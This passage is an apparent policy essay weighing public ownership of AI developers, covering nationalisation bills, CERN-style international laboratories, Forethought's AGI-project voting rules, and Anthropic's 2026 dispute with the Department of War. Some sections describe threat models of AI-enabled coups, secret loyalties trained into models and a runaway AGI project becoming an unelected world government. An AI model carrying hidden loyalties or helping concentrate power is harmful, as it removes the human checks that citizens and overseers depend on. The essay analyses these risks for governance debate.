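In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for nationalisation without waiting for a crash. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to a few oligarchs. When readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he would never support one. He also complains that the AI business is embedding itself in the security state. Nationalisation would end the owners' profits from that relationship,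 but the government would then own the companies that supply its security agencies.

The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, as Goble stresses in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*. OpenAI alone would cost about $1.25 trillion at its November valuation, more than six times the $200 billion annual federal research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders cite. Their plan avoids most of this cost by waiting until the companies are nearly worthless. The Sanders bill takes the shares as a tax, but the Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders may challenge it in court.

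OpenAI and Anthropic can still raise so much money from investors that neither is about to end up in government ownership. OpenAI cut its fundraising target and delayed its stock-market listing, Nairametrics reported, but it still raised $11 billion in early November. Later that month Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in what *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026) calls the largest initial public offering on record.

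Even if a takeover cost little, the government might lose the people who made the companies valuable. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil-service pay and let those who object leave. Lockwood's warning about government recruitment applies even more strongly here, because these researchers already have experience that a competitor would pay for. Goble likewise points out that the most knowledgeable people at any seized company can leave.

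| Proposal | Public share | Who would use the votes | What the public owner could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half of each company | A seven-member commission | Who sits on the board, in most cases; it could also block any decision that shareholders must approve |
| Voluntary stake | About 5%, in the version Altman floated | Not settled in public | Very little |
| Kalash's passive fund | Small, perhaps 1% to 5% | Nobody, or the fund up to a legal cap | How to spend its returns |
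| Schneier and Sanders' national laboratories | The whole company, if it fails | Public agencies that Congress oversees | Everything, including the behaviour specification |

### An owner that is also the regulator

DeHaven's objection to the government regulating companies it partly owns also applies to AI companies, and the government is often their customer too. Kalash warns that the government may investigate a company less aggressively after taking a stake in it, and that companies could offer the government a small stake in exchange for political leniency. Axios points out that a stake gives the government a financial reason to help the companies grow.

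The conflict grows with the government's stake. Suppose a regulator is considering whether to delay OpenAI's next model for more safety tests, and the delay would cut the company's value by a tenth, or $125 billion at the November price. A government with a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion, while one with half the shares would lose more than $60 billion.

Defenders of public stakes can point out that governments already gain from corporate profits through taxes and still regulate the companies that pay them. But a tax on all companies gives a government little reason to favour one of them, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. Altman's suggestion that every leading company contribute would reduce that bias, as would the Sanders bill, but under either proposal the government would still be tempted to protect the industry as a whole.

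In response, Kalash proposes separating the fund from the regulators and forbidding any exemption from competition or liability law. Separation would stop an agency from managing shares in a company it inspects. But the President would still appoint the heads of many regulatory agencies and take political credit when the fund did well.

The Sanders bill instead deals with the problem by directing the commission to pursue public safety as well as solvency and by banning bailouts. But it would also encourage every citizen to expect an annual payment, and voters who relied on that payment might oppose safety rules that reduced it. The Common Dreams op-ed *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that Anthropic's reported $518 billion of computing commitments, most of which cannot be canceled, would make its shareholders resist any pause in development. A government that owned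 half the company would face some of the same pressure.

### One shareholder in every boardroom

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that the same commission would have votes in companies that are supposed to compete. American law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The Forum fears that directors with a common mandate would steer their companies in the same direction. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how companies compete, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every director has the same goals.

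The Forum overstates its case in calling common ownership generally illegal, since large index funds routinely own shares in competing companies. But those funds seldom have their own directors on the boards, while the commission would have directors on every company's board. If two competitors both raised their prices, a court would struggle to tell whether the commission had encouraged it.

The ban on coordination is also a problem for people who support the bill on safety grounds. Suppose the commission thinks no company should release a certain kind of model until it passes a new test. A company that delays alone will lose customers to its competitors, so it makes sense to delay them all. But voting for the same delay at every company would probably count as coordinating competitors. The commission could still restrain companies one at a time, but it would need Congress or a regulator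 to slow them all down together.

### Political control of an information technology

Adam Thierer opposes any government ownership of AI, even a small stake. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would have to decide which companies deserve support, which technical approaches to pursue and which uses to permit. He thinks this would slow innovation and endanger free speech. He would instead address concerns about AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

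Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker reply that private control of AI is already a political problem, because a handful of companies are changing work and public debate without giving the public a meaningful say. They criticise the Trump administration for acquiring stakes with little or no public debate, but do not think this discredits public equity. They note that governments elsewhere own all or part of companies such as Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, and argue that this has limited how many jobs move abroad.

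These examples show that a public shareholder can influence where a company employs people. They are limited evidence about influence over speech, because carmakers, unlike AI models, don't answer millions of questions about politics every day. Kalash would forbid the government from using its stake to direct what models say, but the Sanders bill contains no such rule. Adding one would answer part of Thierer's objection, though directors could still make their wishes known informally.

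Regulation raises the same fear. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, predicts that a federal department with power to approve models would use that power to censor them, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). But a company can challenge a published rule in court and journalists can report on it, while a request from a director who represents half the shares may never become public.

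Some people's support also depends on which government would own the shares. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, compared President Trump's equity stakes to Nazism, Wilkins and Tucker report. Goble reports that in November Reich urged Democrats to prepare to nationalise SpaceX. He may have good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but a fund that one administration creates will pass to the next.

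Foreign customers would have no vote in choosing these administrations. A European hospital deciding whether to send patient records to an American model would have to consider that the American government owned half the company and had directors on its board. Supporters can reply that Washington already has considerable power over these services. Freedom Bunker reports that in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and that the company cut off everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship. A government stake would still make matters worse, because directors can see confidential business plans and influence a service without issuing an order that customers would notice. A passive fund without board seats would cause less concern.

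### After the November elections

When Sanders introduced his bill, Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won Congress in November, but according to Freedom Bunker, which cites Reuters, their plans involve regulation, including independent safety tests for leading models and rules on when companies are liable for harm. Before the election, senior senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

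Such a law would let the public veto the most dangerous releases without owning any shares. It would also make the government explain its decisions to a judge, which the Sanders bill does not require of the commission. Ownership would still have an advantage, because a director can object to a bad decision that breaks no rule and can learn about it months before a regulator would.

Sanders's wealth-fund bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so he would have to introduce it again. He called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December, The New Republic reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. He has said he will revive a different bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. That bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence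 and permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence, whoever owns them.

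## The case for an international public laboratory

Each plan described so far would leave one government in charge of whatever the public owned. Under a CERN for AI, a president or prime minister who wanted to misuse the models would first have to win over other governments. Some people use the label for a European research centre that would try to catch up with American companies, and others use it for a single project that would absorb the leading laboratories. Both groups cite CERN itself as proof that states can share a large and expensive scientific institution.

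### How its members govern CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 through a treaty called its convention. According to an essay from Chatham House, a London think tank, each member state sends two delegates to the governing Council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but has one vote, and a simple majority decides. The convention scales contributions to national income, so a large economy pays far more than a small one for the same vote. It also bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

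The voting rule lets smaller members outvote the biggest contributor. That contributor could threaten to stop paying, but members commit to at least seven years of funding, according to *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The ban on military work rules out the order a government would be most tempted to give, and the duty to publish stops any member from keeping a discovery to itself. Chatham House adds that CERN's privileges and immunities as an intergovernmental organisation give it more protection from political pressure than any national laboratory has. The immunities also make it harder for an ordinary citizen to take CERN to court.

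CERN's members have also had little reason to fight over it, because interior ministers don't need measurements of the Higgs boson. Many of them would like an AI model that can read a million intercepted messages overnight. CERN's seventy years are therefore good evidence that states can fund a laboratory together and leave the scientists alone, but weaker evidence that they would do so if the laboratory made something their armies and police wanted.

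### A European blueprint

Petropoulos and colleagues work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that has published two reports on a CERN for AI. The first, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Chips, the networks connecting them and the buildings housing them account for €24.5 billion of an itemised €31.5 billion. Another €4.5 billion would pay for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year, which partly answers Lockwood's objection that governments cannot afford good AI researchers. Electricity and other running costs make up the rest.

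The money would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, housed at no more than five sites. Juijn and colleagues thought this would make the laboratory competitive with the leading private companies by 2026, but companies have kept raising their spending. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. AI chips last about four years on average, so the laboratory would soon need a second large payment. Petropoulos and colleagues expect the European Union, member governments and private partners to provide most of the initial money. The laboratory could later license its models and rent out spare computing power.

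The laboratory would aim to work out how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and to speed up useful applications. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of its computing and staff budget for basic research, such as finding out what happens inside a model. They take much of the structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the precursor of the internet. A programme director would spend three months defending a plan before outside experts, then have five to seven years and considerable freedom to carry it out.

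For the legal form, they recommend a Joint Undertaking, a body that the European Union can create under its existing treaties to run research with governments and companies. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that manages Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty like CERN's would take years. But a Joint Undertaking can still struggle to hire. The European Court of Auditors found that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36, partly because specialists were hard to find.

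A Member Representative Board would sit at the top of the laboratory, with one political representative from each participating country and possibly a Commission representative to break ties. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer politicians to scientists on the board because they think governments will try to influence the laboratory anyway, and that it is better for this to happen openly. The board would appoint and replace the executive director, approve major releases and set the terms of membership, but stay out of daily operations. Countries that invested more could have more votes, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority.

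Two groups of independent experts would advise the laboratory. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, and would publish some of its findings without interference from the managers. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on releases and check that staff followed the safety rules. Neither group could veto a decision. The political board would choose the first members of both. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would later propose their own successors, subject to the political board's approval.

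Membership would start with countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive research. This division follows the two levels of security in the first report, where most research stays open but dangerous models and sensitive programmes get much stronger protection. The laboratory would publish its weaker models as open weights, license riskier ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous ones itself.

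The blueprint differs most from CERN on security work. Juijn and colleagues would allow work in the protected tier on "defensive" technology, including automated cybersecurity, tools for flagging disinformation and intelligence gathering. A government could use a disinformation detector against a foreign propaganda campaign or against its own opposition. CERN's members agreed to exclude all such work, but this laboratory's members would have to decide case by case which uses were acceptable.

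### What the European Union has set up

The President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, she said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission has since compared two initiatives to CERN. The AI Gigafactories are a series of supercomputers across Europe, and AI for Science consists largely of calls for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme.

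Hoos and Irgens lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. In the research-policy outlet Science|Business, they accuse the Commission of playing with words and list six features behind CERN's success. A treaty created CERN. No single government, company or body such as the Commission controls it, and all its money is public. Scientists sit beside political delegates on its Council. Its funding is large and lasts for decades, its people and equipment are in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn back to their home institutions.

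The Commission's initiatives fall far short of this list. Supercomputers in different countries provide machines but no shared body of researchers, and a research grant ends after a few years. The member states have not given a council of equals power over a common laboratory in either case. Hoos and Irgens accurately describe what is missing, though they speak for researchers who would benefit from a large new laboratory.

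The Centre's blueprint would satisfy them only in part. It has a central site and a large budget, but it relies on EU law instead of a new treaty, accepts private money and puts only political representatives on its main board. Petropoulos and colleagues give up some independence to get the laboratory built quickly. That suits a laboratory meant to help European industry catch up, which cannot wait years for a treaty. But a laboratory meant to prevent any single government from controlling a dangerous technology needs rules that a later Commission cannot easily rewrite.

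### One project for the leading models

A laboratory that is a few years behind the companies would not stop any government from misusing the best private models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, therefore proposes that a growing coalition of countries and companies merge their work into one civilian project that eventually leads the field. The project would first build chips and data centres that thieves and spies could not get into, then pool research on safety, and only then push capabilities well beyond human level. Finally, it would distribute the benefits around the world, partly as weaker versions of its models.

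Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher may currently work for different companies, and neither may work for the one with the most capable model. A project with a long lead could also stop and test, which a company with a rival a few weeks behind cannot do. He knows that a merger concentrates power, so he proposes keeping the machines together but spreading out the decisions about them. Governments and the public would have a say in the rules for the models' behaviour, riskier decisions would need approval from more people, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them.

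He admits he doesn't know what to do about military use. His definition excludes it, but he also considers letting the project develop defensive systems and share them widely. He leaves the voting rules open too, so it is unclear who could stop an abuse.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, draws on a different precedent. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as the best people, would have more in common with communications satellites than with particle physics, because it would be valuable commercially as well as strategically. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia created Intelsat to own a worldwide satellite system. The system reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to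 broadcast the moon landing.

Intelsat based votes on each country's use of the system. The United States started with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes beyond the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members could not agree on certain practical questions within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them for good.

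Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four make essential equipment or materials for chipmaking. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other founders would share 15%. Later members could buy most of the rest. The project would pay one or more private companies to build the models, and members would ban the training of frontier models outside it.

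Forethought suggests that Washington might agree to share because it would gain money, talent and first claim on the best chips, and would still win most votes. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machinery. Forethought concedes that such threats look unlikely today and would become credible only if governments believed that AI far beyond human ability was close. The plan is therefore one to keep ready for a crisis, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

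### Who could keep a model from an army

The voting rules matter most when a member wants something the others fear. Suppose a laboratory has nine member states, and the largest pays 52% of the budget while the other eight pay 6% each. One member asks for a copy of the newest model for its armed forces, and all nine vote. The table shows who could block the request.

| Voting rule | If the largest member asks | If a smaller member asks |
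|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote; simple majority | Any five of the other members | Any five of the other members |
| Votes weighted by contribution; simple majority | Nobody | The largest member alone |
| Weighted votes; two-thirds majority | Any six of the smaller members | The largest member alone, or any six of the others |
| Weighted votes; two-thirds majority, plus two-thirds of the member states | Any four of the smaller members | The largest member alone, or any four of the others |

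Under CERN's rule, the largest member needs four allies to give the model to its army, which is a real obstacle. But the rule also lets five small states that together pay 30% of the budget give the model to one of their armies, even if the largest member, which pays most of the budget, objects. Few large countries would join on those terms if the model were dangerous. With weighted votes and a simple majority, the largest member can give the model to its own army and refuse it to everyone else's, which makes the laboratory barely international.

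The last rule is roughly Forethought's rule for major decisions, which include how the models should behave, whether to release their weights and how to deploy them. In Forethought's version, the eight smaller founders have too few votes to block a decision, so their only protection is the requirement that enough states agree. Less important decisions need just a simple majority, which the United States has. A treaty would have to specify which kind of decision a military request is, because the smaller founders would lose their protection if a simple majority could classify it as routine.

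Weighted votes would be less dangerous in a European laboratory, because no member would provide half the money. However, the Centre's blueprint leaves the exact voting weights and thresholds for later negotiation, and the table shows how much depends on them. A ban on military work, like CERN's, would be safer still, since a government would have to get the treaty changed before it could ask for such work. Votes couldn't stop the state that hosts the data centre from taking the model, so Forethought adds technical locks on the machines and the model weights.

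### The distance between voters and the laboratory

Brundage wants the project to be accountable to all of humanity, and Petropoulos and colleagues want the public to be able to verify how it builds its models. Sharing power among states makes it harder for one executive to abuse a model, but it doesn't by itself make the project accountable to the public.

In Bovens's terms, the Member Representative Board would be a proper forum for the executive director, because it could ask for explanations and replace a director whose answers were unsatisfactory. It is much less clear who could question or replace the board, which would operate "without formal external oversight". Petropoulos and colleagues say the board should serve the citizens of all member countries, but they rely on each country's voters to hold their own representative responsible.

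The laboratory might license a model to one member's police, who use it to list protest organisers. A Dutch voter who objects can write to a member of parliament, who can question a minister, who can question the Dutch representative. That representative has one seat among about thirty and may have voted against the licence. If the board meets in private, any minister can claim to have been outvoted, and no parliament can check. Dividing responsibility among about thirty governments worsens what Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

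Publishing each country's vote would help a lot. Making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking would also help, because the European Court of Auditors already examines such bodies, including EuroHPC. But auditors are better at finding unfilled posts and wasted money than at judging whether a board should have released a model.

Secrecy is a harder problem. CERN can publish almost everything it finds, so physicists anywhere can check its work, but an AI laboratory could not safely publish a model that helped people design biological weapons. Under the Centre's blueprint, the fewest people could examine the models that most need outside scrutiny, and partial members would have no access to them. Petropoulos and colleagues want openness to be the normal practice and say that hiding information without a clear security reason could end a programme, but mostly insiders would judge whether the reason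 is clear.

Brundage argues that a model's weights have to stay secret but the project around them does not. The laboratory could tell the public who is able to change a model's behaviour, protect whistleblowers, and let outside scientists study the most capable models on its premises or through a restricted connection. This would expose many abuses without giving anyone a copy of the weights. But he also wants to divide technical secrets among separate teams to limit leaks, and he concedes that dividing them too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

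### Whether inspections should come first

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think a shared laboratory is a distraction. They would start with a treaty that forbids the most dangerous kinds of development, followed by inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check what countries do with nuclear material. They think the world needs enforcement more than research. A European laboratory that trails the companies would not make those companies safer. Merging all the leading laboratories might, but the people who run them are unlikely to agree. Governments have also agreed on a principle before settling the details, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer before limiting particular chemicals.

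This objection is convincing against a catch-up laboratory that its supporters present as a safety measure, but weaker against the economic and scientific reasons for building one. Chatham House thinks a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency may be the better model for governing AI, but still sees a use for a shared laboratory that concentrates on safety research. Such a laboratory could produce tests and auditing tools that inspectors would need and that companies have little reason to pay for. Without legal powers, however, it would depend on the companies for access to their best models and might learn about problems late.

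Forethought's project needs inspections anyway, so that its members can check one another's promises not to train frontier models elsewhere. For a project of this kind, the treaty and the laboratory belong in the same negotiation. A treaty alone would also leave open who should own the models it permits. If a few companies or one government still owned them, the original complaint about accountability would remain.

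Both routes are politically difficult because most of the leading laboratories are in the United States and China, and Chatham House doubts that an international body is as easy to start now as it was after 1945. A treaty that bound only Europe would restrain few of the leading companies, but an international laboratory can at least open with willing countries.

### The fear of an accidental world government

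A successful project might become too powerful for anyone to control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen. The first organisation to build AGI would use it to design better AI, which would in turn design even better AI. If progress were fast enough, the project could soon run most of an economy, build an army of machines and disarm its opponents. Its governing board, which decides what the models are for, would then be an unelected world government.

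Forethought does not claim that this will happen. Whether it does depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether the project needs outside help. But sharing ownership makes one part of the problem worse. A government can send the police to a company that grows too powerful, and rival countries can threaten to cut off a government's supply of chips. An alliance that includes the main chip suppliers has fewer rivals that could restrain it.

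Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition to one company or one country, because members would watch each other and resist any partner that turned authoritarian. It would restrict control to democracies and give each a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by increasing its population. It would offer other countries a share of the benefits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Forethought calls it unjust that most of the world's people would have no vote, but doubts that the US government would accept anything broader. It also considers moving from one ruler to several democracies far more valuable than extending control from those democracies to all countries.

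The members would also agree in advance to replace the arrangement within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat offers some evidence that this could work. Its founders promised to renegotiate, and under the agreement that took effect in 1973, the United States accepted a limit of 40% of the votes and the American company that had managed the satellites began to hand over the job. But Intelsat's other members could build their own satellite systems if the talks failed, as European and Arab countries later did. The members of an AGI project would have promised not to build a rival, and if Forethought's fears about the technology are right, it would be too late to start one by the time the talks began.

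## The case that state ownership strengthens the executive

Unlike a CERN for AI, most plans for public AI involve only one state, and critics fear what its executive could do with a model that reliably obeys. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers have always depended on officials, soldiers and suppliers, who can refuse.
2. Obedient AI systems can replace many of these people.
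3. The private company that develops the AI is one of the remaining parties that can refuse.
4. Public ownership puts that developer under the executive.
5. So, unless something else checks the executive, public ownership raises the risk of abuse that it is meant to reduce.

### Fewer people to refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar defend the first two premises in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI more capable than people would let a leader replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to that leader.

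They describe two other dangers. The head of an AI project could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later adopts, or a few senior people could keep the most powerful models for themselves. They think all of this could happen even in an established democracy. Among other remedies, they recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A government that relied entirely on its own model would be going against this advice.

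An executive can also abuse AI without attempting a coup. For example, an interior ministry might want a list of protest organisers. If twenty officials handle the work, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If a model replaces eighteen of them, the chance falls to 19%. The model's developer could also refuse. A private developer might have, say, a 30% chance of doing so, but if the state owns the developer, its manager is no more likely to refuse than any other official.

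| Chance that someone refuses or leaks | Private developer | State-owned developer |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty officials | 91% | 89% |
| Two officials and an AI model | 43% | 27% |

The percentages are invented, and real officials influence one another, but the example shows why the second premise matters so much. Who owns the developer makes a large difference only once AI has replaced most of the people who would otherwise have to cooperate.

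The premise that AI can replace people is much stronger for surveillance workers than for soldiers, because models can already read and sort messages but can't arrest anyone. In both cases, it assumes that the models reliably follow instructions.

### One developer or several

Hadshar and Davidson come closest to defending the third and fourth premises, about the developer, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a single project to work more closely with the US government than several companies would, partly because several companies would have to share one president's attention. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other. There would be no rival companies with the skill and motive to expose misconduct, such as a secret loyalty. Without competitors, the project would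 have no commercial need to sell its best models, so it could keep them for itself and the government.

Safeguards could reduce these risks. For example, the project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, or the law could bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government can drop such rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

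Hadshar and Davidson call their work a rough research note and say it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, and its weights might be harder to steal. They list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could protect its weights, or regulation might fail to stop companies from racing. A project might also be designed to reliably prevent a coup, though they have seen no convincing design. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and a reader who thinks it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a slower race.

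They are concerned with how many developers there are, not who owns them. Most of their argument does not apply to a public option, because it adds a developer and leaves the private ones in place. But a public option would still give the government a model to use if every company refused, which is the independence from suppliers that Sitaraman and Pascal want.

### What the Department of War demanded

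In 2026 a private developer, Anthropic, did refuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of its dispute with the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms of use allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision.

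These two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the department's requests, alter the model or shut it down. The company could refuse to sign a contract or to supply a new version, but it had no technical means of stopping an officer who broke the terms.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for Claude to be available "for all lawful uses" on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency may be able to buy location records for millions of people lawfully, but until recently it had too few analysts to study them all. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move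 to another supplier.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January that every AI contract permit any lawful use. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work.

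Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. He would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Since the two prohibitions existed only in the contract, the government might have needed little more than an order setting them aside. Forcing the company to retrain Claude would have been much harder, because its engineers would have had to cooperate. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so the courts never had to decide how far the act reaches.

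On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military.

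The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said "we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from department systems within 180 days.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. Congress passed one of them after becoming concerned about attacks on military networks. It covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech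 and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Judge Lin thought that Hegseth's threat to declare the company essential to national security contradicted the claim that it was a danger, but she accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

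The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the department by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The court said the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

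Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. For now, the department can exclude Anthropic, and contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may use it, MeriTalk reported. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April after Lin provisionally blocked its measures, according to a brief from TechNet and other trade associations (2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

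By late November the full court had not announced a decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A check, or a company overriding a government

On one reading, Anthropic acted as a check on the executive. It refused a powerful government customer over the surveillance of the government's own citizens, and accepted heavy losses. Its refusal brought the department's demand before judges and reporters, who could question that demand, though the company itself cannot be a forum in Bovens's sense because it has no standing to make a minister explain himself.

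On the other view, an unelected company tried to overrule an elected government. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when military operations depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in December that the department call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception, but a commander in battle could hardly wait for an answer.

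The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the two sides were mainly arguing about who should decide which uses are allowed.

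Thayer is right that an army can't depend on a supplier that might withhold permission during a war. That is a good reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it doesn't justify telling contractors to stop unrelated business with the company. Lin found that the law she was applying gave Hegseth no power to do so. Some see Anthropic's refusal as a check, but there is no evidence that it prevented any surveillance or stopped any weapon, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break.

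### If the government had owned Claude

Under public ownership the dispute would have gone differently, depending on the form of ownership.

| | Anthropic in 2026 | Ministry-run model | Public corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the demand would be | A contract term | An instruction to staff | A request or an instruction, depending on the founding statute |
| How someone could refuse | The chief executive declined in public | An official could object, resign or leak | The board could decline, if the statute allowed it |
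| What the executive could do next | Exclude the company or try to compel it | Reassign or dismiss the official | Cut the corporation's funding or, where the law allows, replace its board |
| Who could go to court | The company | A dismissed official, or a citizen who could show harm | Possibly the corporation, as well as dismissed staff and harmed citizens |

If a ministry had run Claude, Hegseth's January order might have settled the dispute. He would have had no contract to renegotiate and no reason to set a public deadline. A department cannot sue itself for retaliation, and without a lawsuit the emails between Michael and Amodei might never have become public. The government would also have held the weights and employed the engineers, so it could have told them to remove any refusals trained into the model.

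Some obstacles would have remained. Surveillance law would still have applied, and engineers who objected could have resigned, which would have mattered if they were hard to replace. A public corporation might have resisted for longer, depending largely on whether the president could dismiss its directors at will. Under the Sanders bill, Anthropic's managers could still have refused, but a commission with half the votes could have replaced the directors who supported them.

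The fourth premise, that public ownership puts the developer under the executive, is therefore close to true for a ministry, but whether it holds for other forms of ownership depends on the law.

### Another supplier will usually agree

The first reply disputes the third premise, that a private developer can refuse. Anthropic could refuse, but the department had other suppliers. When a task is divided among officials, any one of them can stop it by refusing, but competing suppliers can stop it only if they all refuse. If five companies each independently have a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about one in 400.

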